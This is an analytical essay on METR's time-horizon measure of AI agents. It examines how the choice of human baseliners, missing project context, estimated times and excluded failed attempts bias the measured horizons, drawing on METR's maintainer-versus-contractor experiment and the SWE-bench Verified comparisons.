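# Low-context human baselines in measurements of AI agents' time horizons

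## What a time horizon measures and whose time it uses

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files and keep working over many steps. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the chart of that trend the most famous in AI.

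METR wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improved. An ordinary benchmark gives the percentage of its tasks that a model solves, and within a few years the best models solve nearly all of them. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but 90% on the old one can't be compared with 20% on the new one. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both benchmarks on the same scale.

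### How the measurement works

The procedure starts with a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew 170 from three collections: 66 single-step items that take people a few seconds, 97 tasks from a benchmark called HCAST that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning problems, each a day long, from another benchmark called RE-Bench. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a trading simulator to run thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added far longer and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot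 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

People, whom METR calls baseliners, then complete timed attempts at the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times have a long tail, and the geometric mean stops one very slow attempt from dominating the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and used a value from an expert instead.

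Agents attempt each of the same tasks about eight times in the 2025 paper and six times in METR's current practice. A scoring program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent generally has to reach a threshold that METR chose to represent human performance to succeed.

The last step relates the two sets of results. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, fitted separately to each agent:

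p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human time, which the baseliners supply. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. The fitting procedure uses the agent's successes and failures to estimate β, which sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 0.5.

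For example, an agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed about 30% of the time on a task that takes people 8 hours. Using natural logarithms, log 2 − log 8 is −1.39, multiplying by 0.6 gives −0.83, and σ(−0.83) is about 0.30. On a half-hour task, the sign of the difference flips and the predicted success rate is 70%. The agent's 80% horizon, the human time at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is about 12 minutes. Real agents in the 2025 paper had somewhat steeper curves. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

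The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so a horizon of two hours means two hours of a baseliner's time. If every baseliner had worked three times as fast, each t would drop to a third. The agents' successes and failures would stay the same, so each h would also drop to a third.

The logistic curve is used for convenience, and other curves can also estimate the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the horizon as the human time at which an agent's average success rate, over tasks of that length, falls to the chosen level. Their more flexible curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks in METR's suite were hardly more difficult for agents than two-minute ones. A tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

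### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run without supervision. Many people assume the second meaning, but METR rejects it outright in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent could also run all night on a task that takes a person ten minutes and still fail it.

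Combining many small jobs does not lengthen a time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the previous attempts can understand.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks with human times between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of agent-task pairs, all the repeated runs had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each run were an independent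 draw from the fitted curve. Features of a task other than its human time therefore affect the outcome a good deal, and dependence on context may be one of them.

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors cautioned managers that a company can't necessarily hand over to an AI agent every task shorter than its time horizon. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

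### Who the baseliners are

METR hires outside contractors for the longer tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR's own employees timed the tasks that take seconds. The two groups made more than 800 attempts in the 2025 paper, totaling 2,529 hours. The contractors made 558 of those attempts and succeeded in 286.

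To make conditions comparable, METR generally gives its baseliners, who are contractors, the same instructions and computing environment as the agents. It records their screens and audio to catch cheating. On the HCAST tasks, baseliners earn one bonus for a successful solution and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. On the RE-Bench problems, they instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the human time at eight hours and used the average score to decide what counts as a success.

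David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), why METR times only people with the relevant expertise. He argued that timing random passers-by would produce numbers with little meaning, since they do not do this kind of work. METR wants people who would plausibly be doing such tasks in the world, so that a one-hour horizon has an obvious practical meaning. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this ignores a real difference in difficulty. Someone who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer for it than most people need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein agreed that the measure leaves this out and said that METR intended it to. Other benchmarks already measure how rare the necessary expertise is. By timing only people who have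 that expertise, METR hopes to get closer to measuring something like the number of steps an agent can carry through.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the baseliners as a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. The sample is certainly small for any single task. But a wider sample recruited the same way would still lack context, because METR chooses people for the skill a task requires, not for prior knowledge of the project.

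### Context and skill

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use on a task but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Their example is a maintainer, the developer responsible for a software package, fixing a bug in it. She can guess at the cause because she remembers earlier bugs in the package, and she knows the code well enough to find the faulty lines quickly. She also knows her organisation's current priorities, so she can tell whether a quick patch is enough or the problem needs a thorough repair.

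An excellent programmer who first opened the package that morning has none of this. She is a low-context worker, and the maintainer is a high-context one. She may be the better programmer and still take much longer, because she has to read code that the maintainer wrote and guess at the priorities. A task is context-dependent if low-context workers take much longer on it than high-context workers.

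Forgotten general knowledge is easy to mistake for missing context, which is knowledge that a search engine cannot supply. When METR staff reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts, they found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). They lost time this way, but forgetting how to do port forwarding does not count as missing context, because it works the same way in every company and plenty of outsiders know it.

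Kwa and colleagues also point out that their baseliners know far less about the work than an average employee does, which tends to lengthen the measured times, but are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which tends to shorten them. These effects may not cancel out. The comparison also depends on the employer. The January 2026 note for METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. Employees at such a company have more context than the baseliners and may also be more skilled, in which case both differences would make the baseliners slower.

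### Why the tasks are self-contained

METR limits the problem by writing tasks that need little context. An HCAST task comes with instructions of between a sentence and a few paragraphs, plus any code, data and documentation the solver needs. METR had at least one person complete each task using these materials. METR says it designs tasks this way to be fair to both humans and agents. If a task relied on an earlier conversation, a contractor and an agent would both fail it for reasons that have little to do with ability.

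There are practical reasons too. A benchmark task has to be a self-contained piece of work that someone can finish within a time limit and a program can score. It would also be hard to time several independent people on work that requires years of experience with one project, because only two or three people may have that experience, and they have probably already done the work.

The drawback is that the tasks are less like ordinary jobs. Lee notes that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks, involve other people, and have goals that shift along the way. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this difference by checking their longer tasks for 16 properties of "messy" real work, such as limited resources or real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Messiness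 is a broader idea than context, though the two often occur together.

Self-contained tasks reduce insiders' advantage but do not remove it. METR says that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs have much more context than either the baseliners or the agents. It advises reading a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. It also warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

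This advice leaves open whether insiders would do equivalent work faster than baseliners, and by how much. It also leaves open whether agents succeed on context-dependent work as often as their horizons suggest.

A hypothetical case shows why they need separate answers. A repair takes a newcomer two hours and the maintainer twenty minutes. The agent from the earlier example, with its 2-hour horizon and β of 0.6, attempts it. A manager who thinks in terms of her own staff puts twenty minutes into the formula and expects success about 75% of the time. If the job is as hard for the agent as for a newcomer, she should have used two hours, and the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon is then accurate, and her only mistake was using the maintainer's time. The agent might also succeed less than half the time if it is worse than a human newcomer at working out what nobody wrote down, and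 then neither person's time would give the right prediction. Or it might do better, since it can read a large body of code in minutes.

Kwa and colleagues ran a small test of both questions on issues from one of METR's code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

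## Maintainers and contractors timed on the same issues

The issues, which are entries in a project's list of bugs and wanted changes, came from a repository where METR keeps code for analyzing agents' results and plotting their time horizons. Kwa and colleagues picked five that METR staff had to fix anyway and that were too recent for any model to have learned the fixes in training. One of the five covered two unrelated changes, so METR split it, making six tasks.

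The maintainers recorded how long each fix took them. METR also gave the issues to outside contractors and to agents, and maintainers scored the results by hand as if they were reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a repository). A solution got 1 if a maintainer could merge it into the project as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite.

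METR also tried having contractors score the solutions. Their scores were less reliable, correlating with one another at only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for maintainers' scores. Contractors were slower at judging fixes as well as writing them, taking 8 minutes on average to judge a solution, compared with 3.5 for maintainers.

Four of the six tasks have times from both groups:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
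|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: a missing folder stops a plotting script | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Issue 8: a correction to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9-2: half of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| Issue 11: comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Each ratio is the contractor's time divided by the maintainer's, and METR's range of 5 to 18 comes from these four ratios. In total, the maintainers needed 35 minutes for the four tasks and the contractors needed just under six hours.

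Only two of the contractors' solutions earned full marks. The comments for Issue 11 were good enough to merge despite small flaws, but the contractor on Issue 8 stopped after 113 minutes with a solution that a maintainer would have sent back. Counting only successful attempts, as METR does in its main benchmark, would exclude Issue 8 and leave ratios from 14 to 19. If the contractor had continued until the fix was mergeable, the ratio for Issue 8 would have been higher than 5.7, so the bottom of METR's range is too low. The contractor on Issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version of the task, but Kwa and colleagues don't say what the difference was.

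METR has no contractor times for the other two tasks. One took a maintainer 20 minutes. The other, the remaining half of Issue 9, took 235 minutes, and it was the only long task in the set.

### What the contractors lacked

The text of Issue 1 is little more than an error message. A script in METR's data pipeline tried to save a chart in a folder that didn't exist, and the pipeline stopped. The fix is to add a step that creates the folder. Someone who runs this pipeline every week can see that from the message and knows which file to open. A newcomer has to learn what the pipeline is, how its stages fit together and how to run it before the message makes much sense.

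Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase. They give two examples of questions that came up, which were what DVC is and what bootstrapping is. DVC is a program that tracks data files and reruns an analysis when they change. Bootstrapping, the procedure that Issue 8 asks to correct, estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times.

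Like port forwarding, neither of these counts as context. A contractor who had used DVC in another job would have lost less time on a project built around it, but would still have known nothing about METR's repository. So the ratios reflect every difference between METR's staff and the contractors, and missing context is only one of these, though probably a large one.

Issue 11 is a cleaner example. The task was to add simple comments to ten files, which took the maintainers less than five minutes and the contractor 93 minutes. Typing a comment takes seconds and requires no unusual tool, but the writer presumably has to know what each file is for, and the maintainers already knew.

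*How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* (2025) reports that developers who know a codebase tend to guess the cause of a defect and test that guess directly. In unfamiliar code, they usually start by working out the architecture, and know too little to form a good guess easily. This explains why there is a gap between maintainers and contractors, but not why it should be as large as sixteenfold.

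### Which clock fits the agents

METR ran 107 attempts with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. Their scores are now out of date. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours and 49 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for o1. The experiment still matters because it was the first to compare agents with both maintainers and contractors on the same issues.

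On the missing-folder task, o1 averaged 0.875, Claude 0.45 and GPT-4o 0.35. On Issue 9-2, Claude scored 1.0 every time, o1 averaged 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0. The agents failed almost completely on the other four tasks. In 76 attempts, their only points came from GPT-4o on Issue 11, where its average of 0.02 over 12 attempts corresponds to a single score of 0.25.

Kwa and colleagues noticed that these results made little sense when measured against the maintainers' times. Issue 11 was the simplest task for a maintainer, yet agents with horizons well above five minutes never produced a mergeable solution. Their failure is much less surprising if the human time is 93 minutes.

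The logistic formula for time horizons makes the comparison more exact. The table below applies it to the four tasks that have both times, using each model's horizon on METR's main tasks and a β of 0.8. (A β of 1 would move each prediction by five points or less.)

| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
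| GPT-4o | 9 min | 55% | 14% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 75% | 29% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 79% | 34% | 43% |

Average scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates. Even so, the success rates predicted from the contractors' times are within about ten points of the average scores for every model, while those predicted from the maintainers' times are off by 36 points or more.

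This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers very few different tasks, and repeated attempts at one task are weak evidence about the next. On the four tasks in the table, o1 nearly always succeeded on two and always failed on two. If the maintainers' times were the right ones, and each of the six tasks is treated as one that o1 either can or can't do, the formula predicts that o1 should manage about four. It managed two, and a result that bad or worse would happen by luck about 8% of the time. The other two models don't add much, since models tend to fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues were suitably cautious, calling the agents' results "not inconsistent" with contractors' times and saying that horizons *may* correspond better to the labor of a low-context worker.

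Agents and contractors also failed for different reasons. The agents knew what DVC and bootstrapping were, but METR thought they struggled with the larger context needed to work in a real codebase. If a newcomer is slow because a tool is unfamiliar and an agent fails because it misunderstands the project's structure, the newcomer's time may predict the agent's failure on one issue but not on another.

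Another small test in the same paper made a task slower for people but easier for an agent. To make a search for a fact in a folder of documents more confusing, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. METR could not have predicted this improvement from human times, whichever people it timed.

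Samuel Albanie, in a comment on the paper, attributes part of the agents' difficulty to missing context. Staff can draw on chat threads, emails, plans, old terminal sessions and years of previous issues, and the agents had none of this. He expects agents given the same material to gain most of what people gain from onboarding, because they can read it much faster. METR's experiment didn't test that. I doubt that missing context explains Issue 11, though, because the agents had all ten files.

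*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* takes the experiment in another direction. Most software development depends on context, so the essay argues that METR should compare agents with people who have it, on tasks that need it, and that designing tasks to need less context avoids the problem instead of solving it. For a decision about automating a job I think this is right. The alternative to an agent is usually the maintainer, and her five minutes are what the agent has to beat. If reviewing an attempt takes her 3.5 minutes, the METR average, then more than 70% of attempts have to be good before handing over a five-minute fix saves her any time. (The real threshold would be somewhat lower, since easy issues were quicker to review.)

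But the essay's proposal would make the horizon less useful for its other purpose, predicting success. Three of the four paired tasks each took maintainers five minutes, yet o1 scored 0.875, 0.85 and 0 on them, so the maintainers' times don't predict the difference. Contractors did take longest on the task o1 failed, at 93 minutes compared with 81 and 69 for the other two, though gaps that small between single attempts could easily be chance.

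### The check on SWE-bench Verified

METR also compared contractors' times with annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Its tasks are real issues from large open-source projects such as Django, a web framework, and matplotlib, a plotting library. The benchmark's creators selected issues that are well specified and whose fixes a program can check. They had annotators sort the tasks into four groups by how long a fix should take, without timing anyone: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

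The annotators were told to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR describes their estimates as meant to represent a high-context maintainer's time. That description seems too generous to me, because a maintainer may have spent years with the codebase. The imagined engineer would still know it better than METR's contractors did when they started.

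METR had contractors attempt six of the tasks. Annotators had estimated that four of them would take under 15 minutes each, and these took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, each took between two and three hours.

To compute time horizons, METR assigned each group a single time, the geometric mean of the group's limits, which is 3.9 minutes for the shortest group and 120 minutes for the group of one to four hours. The contractors' geometric mean on the short tasks was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assigned value. Their average on the longer tasks was 131.6 minutes, about 10% above the assigned value. Some of the eightfold gap comes from METR's assumption that the shortest group starts at one minute. The contractors' time on the short tasks was a little over twice that group's upper limit of 15 minutes.

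The estimates therefore run far too low for easy tasks, by a contractor's clock, and about right for hard ones. This distorts the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
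| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

Claude 3 Opus could solve only some of the easiest issues, so its horizon depends heavily on the 3.9 minutes that METR assigned to them. If those issues take a newcomer half an hour, its horizon should be several times longer. The horizon of o1 depends more on harder issues, where the estimates match the contractors' times. The low estimates for easy issues therefore shorten the weak models' horizons but leave the strongest model's roughly unchanged, which makes progress look faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's own tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. METR calculated a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, about half the 143 days it calculated for 2024 models on its own tasks.

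If every task's time were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. In the SWE-bench comparison, the error depends on the length of the task. Using insiders' times makes progress look faster when their speed advantage is mostly on short tasks, and would make it look slower if the advantage were mostly on long tasks.

I would not attribute the whole difference to how the human times were obtained. The annotators were guessing, and some of the gap on easy tasks may be misjudgment unrelated to familiarity. METR took the agents' results from the benchmark's public records instead of running the agents itself, and it had results for only six models. It timed nobody on tasks in the group of 15 minutes to an hour, where the horizons of the best models of 2024 fell. The agreement on long tasks is based on only two issues, and any time between one and four hours would have counted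 as a match. The benchmark also accepts a solution if it passes automated tests, an easier standard than the review in METR's repository. METR (2026) later had four maintainers review 296 AI-written solutions to see how much that difference matters.

### How far to trust the ratios

Four pairs of times from one repository are too few to give a precise ratio of contractor time to maintainer time. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, which suggests rounding. If the 5 minutes listed for Issue 1 could be anything from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, the ratio for that issue could be anywhere from 11 to 32. METR also lists only one contractor time for each task.

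*Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how AI assistants affect later work on the same code, collected 72 completion times for a single task in code that was new to the developers. The longest time, 13 hours, came from an advanced Java developer who hadn't used the language for years and had spent another 12 to 16 hours studying the current tools. The developer took only two to four hours to get the required test to pass and spent most of the remaining time tidying up the code. If METR had hired someone like that, or someone who stops as soon as the test passes, any of its ratios could look very different.

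The maintainers may also have had a head start. People who work on a small internal repository tend to write its issues themselves, often after looking into the problem. The maintainer who fixed the missing folder may already have known the answer when she started the clock, in which case her five minutes covered only typing the fix. Kwa and colleagues don't say who wrote the issues or when the maintainers started counting. A head start would make the ratios too high as a measure of how much faster insiders are at a problem that is new to everyone.

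Contractors' measured time included reading the instructions and getting the project running, whereas a maintainer already has a working copy on her computer. METR evidently regards this as a real advantage, because when it tested agents on other open-source projects for its *Research Update* (2025), it installed everything beforehand to put them in a position comparable to a maintainer's. Setup can't account for most of the gap, though. If every contractor spent half an hour on setup and instructions, subtracting that time would lower the ratios to between 4 and 13. Newcomers also spend this time mainly on their first day. The same contractor would probably have been much faster on a fifth issue, but nobody measured that. Four pairs are too few to show whether missing context multiplies the length of a task or adds a roughly fixed amount of time at the start.

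Differences in skill also contribute to the gap. Albanie points out that METR presumably hires people who are good at this kind of work. He rounds the range to about tenfold, given the small sample, and attributes most of it to onboarding that the maintainers had already done. That is a reasonable summary of these four tasks, but I would be reluctant to apply it more widely, and especially to divide a published horizon by ten. METR wrote the benchmark tasks to be self-contained, unlike its own issues, so an insider's advantage on the benchmark should be smaller. The paired tasks also took maintainers 20 minutes or less, whereas the horizons of current agents run to many hours.

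### No later pairs

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published another set of times from insiders and outsiders on the same issues. METR's 2026 note lists the difference between low and high context as a limitation of time horizons but gives no new measurements of it. The human side of the comparison in the *Research Update* covers only insiders, the developers who originally wrote the changes.

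An updated version would need harder issues. For an agent with Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the formula predicts about 96% success on a five-minute task and about 73% on an 81-minute one. Distinguishing these rates would take many tasks. A better test would use issues that take a maintainer hours and a contractor days, though timing people on such issues quickly gets expensive.

It may also be too late to repeat the original conditions. *cyborg evals*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that engineers who are used to AI assistance are now slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. Its example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and takes them 20 today, is invented, but the concern is sensible. Letting everyone use AI would create a different problem, because AI can explain an unfamiliar codebase and so probably helps a newcomer more than the maintainer. The gap between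 them might shrink, and nobody could tell how large it would have been without AI.

The old numbers are still in use. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses the SWE-bench annotators' estimates to describe how complex its tasks are. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates the costs of teams of people and agents. It takes its figure for human effort from METR's estimate of how long substantial SWE-bench Verified issues take, although the developers on a real team would know their own code.

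## Other errors in the human times, and which way they run

Missing context makes METR's human times longer than an insider's would be, which lengthens the horizons. METR's choice of average has the opposite effect. It uses geometric means, and it reports that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs, but a company that pays by the hour should care about the ordinary average, because it pays for every hour of the very slow jobs. Someone who reads a horizon as an amount of paid labor could therefore add about a quarter to it.

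The 25% gap also gives a rough idea of how much people's completion times differ. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a gap that size means one person's time typically differs from the geometric mean by a factor of two or slightly more. A human time based on four successful attempts could easily be off by 50% by chance.

Random errors in the human times mostly cancel out over a large set of tasks. When METR added random errors to its human times, the results barely changed. A bias shared by all the baseliners, such as an unusual level of skill, would not cancel out. If people's times differ mainly because of skill, an engineer faster than five-sixths of the pool would need about half the usual time. Using such engineers as baseliners would make every horizon about half as long, before accounting for any difference in context. Using baseliners closer to the average software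 engineer would lengthen the horizons.

### The attempts that failed

The other large bias arises because Kwa and colleagues used only successful attempts to set the human times. This hardly matters for tasks that take seconds, where 13 of 249 attempts failed, but on the longer tasks 272 of 558 failed.

Suppose three programmers try the same task. One finishes in an hour, another finishes in four hours, and the third gives up after six. METR leaves out the third programmer and takes the geometric mean of the other two times, which is two hours. But the third programmer would have needed more than six hours, so the geometric mean for all three is at least 2.9 hours. Survival analysis would count the abandoned attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. Medical trials use the same methods for patients who are still alive when the study ends. METR accepts that survival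 analysis would lengthen its human times.

METR left the failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons that weren't relevant to the length of the task. This is a good reason to exclude someone who lacked a necessary skill and could never have finished, but a weaker one to exclude someone who got bored or had to leave. A person who needs ten hours has five times as long to get bored as a person who needs two, so slow attempts are more likely to be excluded, even when people quit for reasons unrelated to the task.

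A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If people's times vary by a little over a factor of two, as above, and baseliners quit at a constant hourly rate high enough for half of them to fail, the geometric mean of the successful attempts would be about 30% too short. Correcting it would lengthen the human times of the longer tasks by about 40%, and the horizons of agents that can do such tasks by a similar amount. The correction would be smaller if many of the failures came from people without the right skills, and larger if people tended to quit when they could see that they were far from finishing.

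METR's bonuses for success and for speed may have encouraged contractors to quit. A contractor stuck on a bug for several hours had probably lost the speed bonus and could reasonably doubt she would get the success bonus. An employee with the same bug would usually have to keep going or ask a colleague for help.

### Comparing agents with how often people succeed

METR can also treat its baseliners as an agent and fit the usual curve to their successes and failures. This gives them a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR distrusts the figure because the baseliners had weak incentives to persist. Some could have finished tasks that were counted as failures. Taken literally, the figure would mean that professionals with five years of experience fail at most two-hour tasks, and that GPT-5, with its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, had overtaken them by 2025.

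There is still a good argument for comparing agents' success rates with people's. The 50% level is arbitrary, and people fail at long tasks too. If only a tenth of professionals could complete some month-long task, an agent that completes it 30% of the time is doing well, even though the task is beyond its 50% horizon. On this view, the useful number is the task length up to which an agent succeeds more often than a person.

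The number follows from the logistic formula. Give the agent a 50% horizon h₁ and a slope β₁, and give people h₂ and β₂. Their predicted success rates are equal on tasks of length t when

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

If the agent's success rate falls more steeply than people's, so that β₁ is larger than β₂, the agent is more reliable on tasks shorter than t and people are more reliable on longer ones. When the two slopes are close, the denominator is near zero, so a small change in either slope produces a very large change in t. The table shows this for an agent with a horizon of 4.8 hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.5, and an assumed slope of 0.6. The human values other than the 1.5-hour horizon are also assumptions.

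| People's 50% horizon | People's slope (β₂) | Agent is more reliable on tasks up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 0.3 | 15 hours |
| 1.5 hours | 0.4 | 49 hours |
| 1.5 hours | 0.5 | 1,600 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.4 | 3 hours |

Changing people's slope from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the answer from a little over a week of work to most of a year. If better incentives raised people's horizon to six hours, the agent would do worse than people on tasks longer than three hours. The comparison is worth making, but it would need baseliners with a strong reason to finish, and METR's data on failures can't support it.

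### Fixed and estimated times on long tasks

METR rated all seven RE-Bench problems at eight hours, the time people had to work on them. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average human score. If roughly half of the people reached that score, most of that half presumably did so before their time ran out. METR usually averages the times of successful attempts only, which would give these problems a human time below eight hours. By that standard, the eight-hour rating is too long and raises agents' horizons. But it may be closer to what a typical person needs, since the slower half would have taken longer than eight hours.

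The seven problems made up half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the 170-task suite. The enlarged suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of that length.

Estimated times are a bigger worry for the best agents. In the 2025 paper, 21 of the 169 tasks (about 12%) had a researcher's estimate instead of a measured time. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the enlarged suite had an expert's estimate. METR says most of its longer tasks have no baselines at all. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, points out that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

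It is hard to tell which way the estimates err. Compared with the time a contractor took, the SWE-bench Verified annotators' estimates were far too low for easy issues and about right for two harder ones. A researcher who estimates the time for a benchmark task may already know how to solve it, which makes the task look shorter. In that case, the times for long tasks would be closer to an insider's while those for short tasks are a newcomer's, and the horizons of recent agents would be too short compared with those of older ones. But an estimator could just as easily allow too much time for difficulties that a good engineer would avoid.

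Errors like these change the long-run trend only slightly. The horizon doubled almost twelve times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. Suppose the human times are right for tasks of a few seconds but 30% too short for tasks of a few hours, as in the calculation about failed attempts. Correcting them adds about half a doubling and shortens the doubling time from 207 days to about 199. That change is much smaller than Kwa and colleagues' statistical uncertainty, which ranges from 166 to 240 days. The same error would change the doubling time of recent trends more, because they cover far fewer doublings.

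### What better statistics can fix

METR's published error bars don't account for these biases. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. It calculates such intervals by resampling its tasks and the agents' runs thousands of times and recomputing the horizon each time, while keeping each task's human time fixed. The interval is so wide mainly because there were few long tasks, and it would be just as wide if every human time were twice as long as it should be.

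The choice of curve also affects the measured horizons, especially for the strongest agents. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when a program fits a curve. Correcting it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, its horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the shape of the curve beyond them.

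Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's curve most thoroughly, using 26 AI systems and the 228-task suite. METR assumes that the difficulty of a task for an agent rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α is the agent's ability. The spline f, which is the same for all agents, converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this reduces to METR's formula with the same slope for every agent. A second version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than the spline predicts from its human time. This version comes from item-response theory, the statistics that test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions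 together.

To see whether the extra flexibility helped, they sorted the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and divided the families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and used it to predict the agents' results on the fifth. Both of their models predicted more accurately than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the spline is nearly flat. Some of those agents' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. These agents are years behind the frontier, so the corrections affect the historical trend more than the estimate for any current model.

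Nguyen and Fithian deliberately assume that METR measured the human times well, so their work can't show whether it did. If every human time were half as long, the same spline shifted along the time axis would fit equally well, and every horizon would be half as long. Random errors in the human times could also help flatten the spline, by mixing up tasks that really take 5 minutes with tasks that take 20.

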